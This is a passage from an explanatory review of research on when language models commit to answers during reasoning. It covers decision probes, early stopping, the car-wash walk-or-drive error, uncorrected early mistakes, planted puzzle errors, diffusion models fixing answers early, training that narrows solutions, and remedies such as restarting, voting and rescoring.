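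| Point in the reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Before it begins | 0.66 |
| 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End | 0.98 |

For most of the chain, the probe did little better than the classifier given only the words. As a check, Mendi and Bent trained another version of the model to give its decision without reasoning. A probe predicted that model's decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

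The late jump is harder to interpret. By the end, the model may have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence. The study also took no measurements between 75% and the end, and the analysis used only 196 examples. On longer, more realistic conversations, the probe found a modest signal before the reasoning began. Still, the results fit Cox and colleagues' finding that answers were harder to read in advance in a model trained to reason.

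Mendi and Bent also found a problem with forced answering. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B almost always spoke, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the changes don't show that the second half was important. They happened because interrupting the reasoning pushed the model back towards its default of speaking.

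Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the usual ones than filler did, so that half had some effect. But a forced answer may partly reflect the interruption. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their method, which records what a model would answer if stopped at a given point, even if it would otherwise have kept considering alternatives.

### Stopping at the commitment point

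If a model's answer no longer changes after a certain point, a developer can save time and money by stopping the model there. To do this, the developer has to recognise that point while the model is still writing.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stops once δ reaches the margin and has favoured the same answer for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, the model strongly favoured one answer before it had added anything up, so the rule stopped almost immediately. The answer it returned matched the model's final answer only 51–52% of the time, about chance. On the comparison task, the same rule matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned to each task, which also waited until the model was at least 35–75% of the way through, matched in 89–100% of new responses, though those tests had at most 29 responses per task.

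Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary answer or its final answer after each sentence of its reasoning. When the probe detects a final answer for several sentences in a row, the system ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics. The accuracies for early stopping are approximate.

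| When the system stops | Reasoning saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the chain | None | 80% |
| After five "final answer" sentences in a row | 26% | 78% |
| After the first "final answer" sentence | 39% | 71% |

The probe did better than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length. On three other sets of problems, it saved 6% to 35% of the reasoning, and accuracy fell by up to 11 points. The largest typical saving for any model was 55%. A loss of 9 or 11 points would matter in many uses, though Scalena and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negligible. They do warn against relying on early stopping in medicine or law.

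Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe reached a set level of confidence, then used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions at 95% confidence, and 50% on the science questions at 80% confidence. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's summary gives different savings, the 80% and 30% mentioned earlier, so the exact figures are uncertain.

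Early stopping preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with full reasoning. A perfect detector, which stops each chain of reasoning once its answer can no longer change, would save tokens on every question but return the same 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

A detector that stops too soon can also prevent the model from correcting itself. On the Python question, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have returned the answer for the wrong version of Python.

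## Early mistakes that later reasoning does not undo, 2023–2026

A model that settles early on a wrong answer may keep it however long it reasons. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a simple case in which a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6.

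Extended reasoning hardly helped. In the 200 runs with random sampling, the model recommended walking 95% of the time without extended reasoning and 89% with it. Even when the prompt stated that the car was in the user's driveway, the model recommended walking in at least 85% of runs. One chain of thought that Jo describes covered walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but never established where the car was.

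Jo's first results suggested that reasoning helped, but those runs had a limit of 1,024 tokens. 31 chains of thought hit the limit before the model gave an answer, so they did not count as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared.

The short distance seems to be the cue for walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven open models on the car-wash problem, and all but GPT-OSS 120B preferred walking at 100 metres. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. As the distance increased, the preference for walking faded along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The six models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also attributes the error, which it calls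 salience bias, to the stated distance.

Deciding by distance is a shortcut because it works for most short trips but fails when the vehicle is needed at the destination. To test whether this cue also produced an early answer, Jo used a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs in which Qwen3-8B went on to recommend driving. Walking may therefore be Qwen3-8B's default answer, which longer reasoning occasionally overturns.

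That evidence is preliminary. The reader's performance depended heavily on the wording of the question it was asked, even when it was given activations from the recommendation itself. It identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 of 16 when Jo offered it the two options. The study also covers only one model and one question.

Other models made the same mistake in early 2026. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that most of the 53 failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A company that provides access to many models ran this informal test, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

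Changing the format of the answer can help, but not reliably. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out its answer as a situation, a task, an action and a result. Accuracy rose from 0% to 85%, perhaps because the model had to state the goal before recommending anything. With the same format, Qwen3-8B was wrong in every run. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in 100 runs when the format was used alone, but scored 30% or less when it was part of a longer prompt.

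### Mistakes that become part of the input

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so a wrong assumption it writes down becomes part of the input to every later step. Muru Zhang and colleagues named this effect in a 2023 paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one early deviation grows into a coherent but false account.

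Models trained to reason at length can check their work and start again, which might help them recover from early mistakes. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how well they do so. Each model answered every problem from a 2024 mathematics competition 32 times. The researchers then chose ten wrong responses to problems that the model sometimes got right, kept the first 15% of each, and had the model continue from each opening 16 times.

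Models were almost 20 percentage points less accurate when they continued from the given beginnings than when they started fresh. The test used only ten beginnings per model. It did not check whether each one contained a mistake, so some may have lowered accuracy by starting on a valid method that was hard to finish.

### Thinking traps

Chen and colleagues looked for these mistakes in chains of thought from four models on hard mathematics problems. A separate language model, which had the correct answers, marked the first paragraph where a wrong assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification restricted everything that followed. In one geometry problem, for example, a model assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. The researchers call such a mistake a thinking trap if later checks and fresh attempts do not correct it.

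A trap appeared in 89% of 484 wrong answers. The share ranged from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest, GPT-OSS 120B. A high share is to be expected, because reasoning that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain an uncorrected mistake somewhere. About 44% of the mistakes were in the first fifth of the chain, so more than half came later.

Removing an early mistake gives better evidence of its effect. Researchers cut chains of thought at different places, had models continue from each cut, and measured how often the models reached the right answer.

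| Model | Cut just before the mistake | Cut at a later attempt to check or correct it | Cut at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

For GPT-OSS 20B, restarting before the mistake succeeded more than twice as often as continuing from a point where the model was already questioning its work. Leaving the mistake in the text therefore made success much less likely. But even with the mistake removed, more than 80% of attempts failed, so these problems were hard for the models in other ways too.

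In a further analysis, models also recovered from early mistakes more often than late ones. They recovered from 16–20% of mistakes in the first fifth of the chain but only 10–11% of those in the last fifth, probably because they had more time to notice the early ones. Early mistakes do harm when they go uncorrected, and how early they occur matters less.

### Planting mistakes in puzzles

In Chen and colleagues' study, the problems on which a model made a mistake may simply have been the harder ones. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues avoided this problem in *TopoBench* (2026) by choosing which puzzles to plant mistakes in. They used two grid puzzles, Bridges, in which the player connects numbered islands, and Undead, in which the player places monsters so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, had to continue from a partly completed solution.

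The main comparison used opening moves that were either correct or on a wrong path from the first move. The researchers also tested a single move that broke a rule, and an opening with repeated failed attempts, each undone.

| Opening given to the model | Bridges solved | Undead solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct moves | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Wrong path from the first move | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| One move that breaks a rule | 55.6% | 33.3% |
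| Failed attempts, then undone | 62.2% | 39.0% |

The wrong path lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. When the model started with an empty grid, it did at least as well on Bridges and about as well on Undead as when it started with correct moves, so the lack of correct moves does not explain the drop. The wrong path did no harm on easy Bridges puzzles, but it reduced accuracy from 82% to 43% on medium ones and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. The model could apparently recover when there were few alternatives to search.

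However, these moves were supplied in the prompt, and the model may have relied on them more than it would have on moves it generated itself.

A common fault can do less damage than a rare one. In 455 failed chains of thought, premature commitment appeared in 32% and repeated reasoning in 33%. Deliberately adding repetition lowered accuracy slightly on both puzzles tested, and although the drop was not statistically significant, this does not show that repetition is harmless. Rule-breaking appeared in only 4% of the failures, yet a single illegal move lowered accuracy by about 11 points on each puzzle.

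TopoBench has six kinds of puzzle and three levels of difficulty. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini solved 24% of puzzles overall, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 9%. These results are from early 2026, and later models may do much better.

Long reasoning can also fail when a model has not committed to a wrong alternative. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to find routes through networks. Accuracy fell sharply on long routes even in networks where each point led to only one other, so there was no wrong path to choose.

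### Reasoning that outweighs the image

In models that read images, the written reasoning can override evidence that is still available. *The Image Still Has a Say* classed 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors as premature commitment. It also tracked the model's scores for the answer options on questions the model got wrong. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, at 0.285 to 0.268. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead.

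The researchers then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how the scores changed. By the end of the reasoning, the real image added 0.074 to the right option's score and only 0.015 to the wrong option's. The image therefore still favoured the right answer, but the text had come to favour the wrong one more strongly.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Most language models write from left to right, so an answer at the end of a response can depend on the reasoning before it. Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in almost any order, so the final answer can become permanent while the reasoning before it is still blank. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used this in *Answer First, Reason Later* to observe commitment directly, without a probe or forced answering.

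A response is "answer-first" if its answer became permanent before the model had filled in half of the reasoning tokens. On competition mathematics, 73.9% of responses from the model LLaDA-8B were answer-first. The answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through the process.

On school-level word problems, an instruction to think step by step made the model write its answer before its reasoning more often (24.5% of responses, up from 15.9%) and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. When the model had to fill in the text roughly from left to right, accuracy was 83.2% with the instruction and 82.5% without it.

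This restriction helped more when the model had less space to write in. On competition mathematics, it raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 positions and by 0.4 points with 1,024. When space was short, the unrestricted model used most of it for reasoning written after the answer, too late to change it.

Filling in text from left to right changes the timing of every token, so the researchers ran a more precise test. They reserved one position for the answer to a four-option question and kept the model from filling it until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they blocked a reasoning position that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

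| Model | Nothing delayed | Reasoning position delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying the reasoning position did, by 2.2 to 13.9 points. But the reserved position may have caused part of the problem. Dream-7B filled that position in the first 1% of the process, whereas in ordinary responses to mathematics problems it fixed its answer 42% of the way through. The left-to-right restriction brought no measurable benefit on two sets of programming tasks, where the answer is the whole program and cannot be fixed separately from the working.

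### How training can narrow a model's solutions

Developers commonly train reasoning models on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. This usually raises accuracy on a single try, but several studies have found that a trained model can solve fewer problems than the model it started from when both get many tries. The trained model seems to take the same few approaches each time.

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, then

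pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each try. Another solves the same 80% of problems on every try and never solves the rest.

| Number of tries | 5% chance on every problem | Always solves 80%, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |

The model that solves 80% is better for a user who wants one answer. The other model is more useful if a program can check the answers and pick a correct one, as with many programming tasks.

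In practice, researchers do not know p. They generate n answers to a problem, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k of the answers chosen at random would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one answer in four is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. Random guessing on a four-option question gives at least one right answer in ten tries about 94% of the time. Pass@k may therefore fall after training partly because the model guesses less.

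#### Choices without a stated reason

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that much of the narrowing comes from the training data. A worked solution often takes one of several possible paths without explaining the choice, and a model that imitates it may learn to choose by an irrelevant cue. Some other researchers attribute the narrowing to reinforcement learning itself.

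One experiment tested small models on puzzles made of linked equations. In one puzzle, n is 10, m is n + 12, l is n + 19, and the model has to find x using these and further equations. After n, the model could calculate either m or l, but only l leads to x. Training solutions that worked forwards always followed the branch that leads to x, without explaining why. Solutions that worked backwards from x didn't require this choice.

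With forward solutions, accuracy on one try rose throughout training, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models became very confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong. With backward solutions, pass@k became almost perfect and stayed there. Including a sentence in the forward solutions to explain the choice also prevented the fall.

Listing the same equations in a different order could change which branch a model chose, although the order does not affect the answer. The training data contained nothing the models could use to learn the right choice, and they appear to have learned a spurious feature instead. This shortcut led directly to premature commitment when the models were used.

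Reinforcement learning caused the same narrowing in models that had first learned from forward solutions, but not in those that had learned from backward ones. This is evidence against the idea that it always narrows a model's range. Mingjie Liu and colleagues go further in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of a model's reasoning. The puzzle experiments used models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, so they do not show what happens in much larger ones.

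Varied data helped only when the solutions to each problem varied. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on word problems with equal numbers of solutions in ordinary language and in Python. Pass@k for large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when every problem came with both kinds.

The models could partly recover the lost approaches without more training. Making a model begin its reasoning with a random choice from its eight most likely first tokens raised pass@k late in training, so the models must still have been able to use other approaches. However, sampling every token with more randomness worked almost as well by the end of training. With eight tries, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 73% of problems using varied first tokens and 72% using the better of two settings for extra randomness.

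### Remedies while the model is reasoning

The table compares the remedies by their measured effect on accuracy. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting before a suspected mistake | +1.7, +4.6, +1.5 and −1.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest | 20–39% more tokens, and a trained model to find mistakes |
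| Exchanging partial work between attempts | +4.6 to +6.5 points | Many attempts in parallel |
| Voting over 32 attempts | +13.1 to +15.6 points | About 32 times the tokens of one attempt |
| Delaying the answer position | +2.2 to +13.9 points over an equal delay elsewhere | No extra steps, but only for diffusion models |
| Rescoring the final answer | +2.6 points on average | A second pass over the answer, with access to the model's internals |
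| Prompts to plan, backtrack or check | −9 to +1 points | A longer prompt |

#### Restarting

Chen and colleagues automated the restarts with a method called TAAR (trap-aware adaptive restart). A small trained model reads the chain of thought and predicts where the mistake is and how likely the reasoning model is to recover from it. If the predicted chance is at least 60%, TAAR does nothing. Between 10% and 60%, it restarts the reasoning just before the mistake. Below 10%, it also increases the randomness or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

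Restarting a chain of reasoning unnecessarily can discard good work. On four sets of problems, GPT-OSS 20B averaged 73.9% with TAAR, which leaves some chains alone, but 69.1% when the system restarted at every suspected mistake.

This may be why the method did not help the strongest model. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 80.6% on five sets of problems without restarts and 79.2% with them. Chen and colleagues point out that much of its reasoning was already nearly right and that TAAR's predictions were imperfect. The smaller models' gains came with extra computation, since the restarts used tokens that ordinary reasoning did not get.

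#### Exchange and voting

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* has a model work on the same problem in several parallel attempts. At regular intervals, each attempt produces a summary of at most 256 tokens and receives summaries from some of the others. Sharing generally worked better between dissimilar attempts than between similar ones, presumably because an attempt on the wrong path gains little from others on the same path. When attempts began badly, sharing summaries reduced one model's loss from 19.9 to 7.8 points.

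A simpler way to use parallel attempts is to let them finish separately and take the most common answer. The next table compares the two approaches with DeepSeek's smaller distilled models on three sets of competition problems.

| Model size | One attempt | One attempt, with exchange | Vote of 32 | Vote of 32, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
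| 7 billion parameters | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Voting raised scores far more than exchange alone did. Exchange already requires the parallel attempts, so a developer who uses it could also take a vote with almost no extra computation. Adding exchange to the vote changed the result by only one or two of the 70 problems. Models trained further to use the summaries did better, and the two larger sizes reached 65.6% and 71.1% with voting.

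Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. On the car-wash question, a vote over Qwen3-8B's attempts would almost always choose walking. Voting also cannot make full use of a high pass@k, because a correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts will usually lose the vote. As with ensembles, the mistakes need to differ between attempts.

#### Rescoring the answer

The remedy in *The Image Still Has a Say* keeps the reasoning and recalculates only the final answer. It moves some of the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input counts) from text connected with the current answer to relevant parts of the image.

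Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7.2–17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4–3.4% of right answers wrong. The method depends on evidence outside the reasoning that still supports the right answer. The text of a mathematics problem also remains available to the model, but it may not directly show which answer is right.

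#### Prompts and tools

Telling DeepSeek V3.2 to be more careful did not help in *TopoBench*. The model solved 60% of 100 medium and hard Bridges puzzles with the ordinary prompt, 56% when told to backtrack from dead ends, 54% when told to plan, and 51% when told to check its solution. The best of the nine alternative prompts, which gave an example of someone recovering from a mistake, reached 61%, one puzzle more than the ordinary prompt.

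Giving the model tools that tracked the board worked better. The tools reported, for example, how many bridges each island still needed, but did not suggest moves. On 50 hard puzzles, they raised accuracy from 40% to 50% and cut average token use from about 25,600 to 17,600. When the tools could only make moves and redraw the grid, accuracy fell to 26%. The model seems to have had less trouble planning its moves than working out what the grid still required, information that a warning about premature commitment could not supply.
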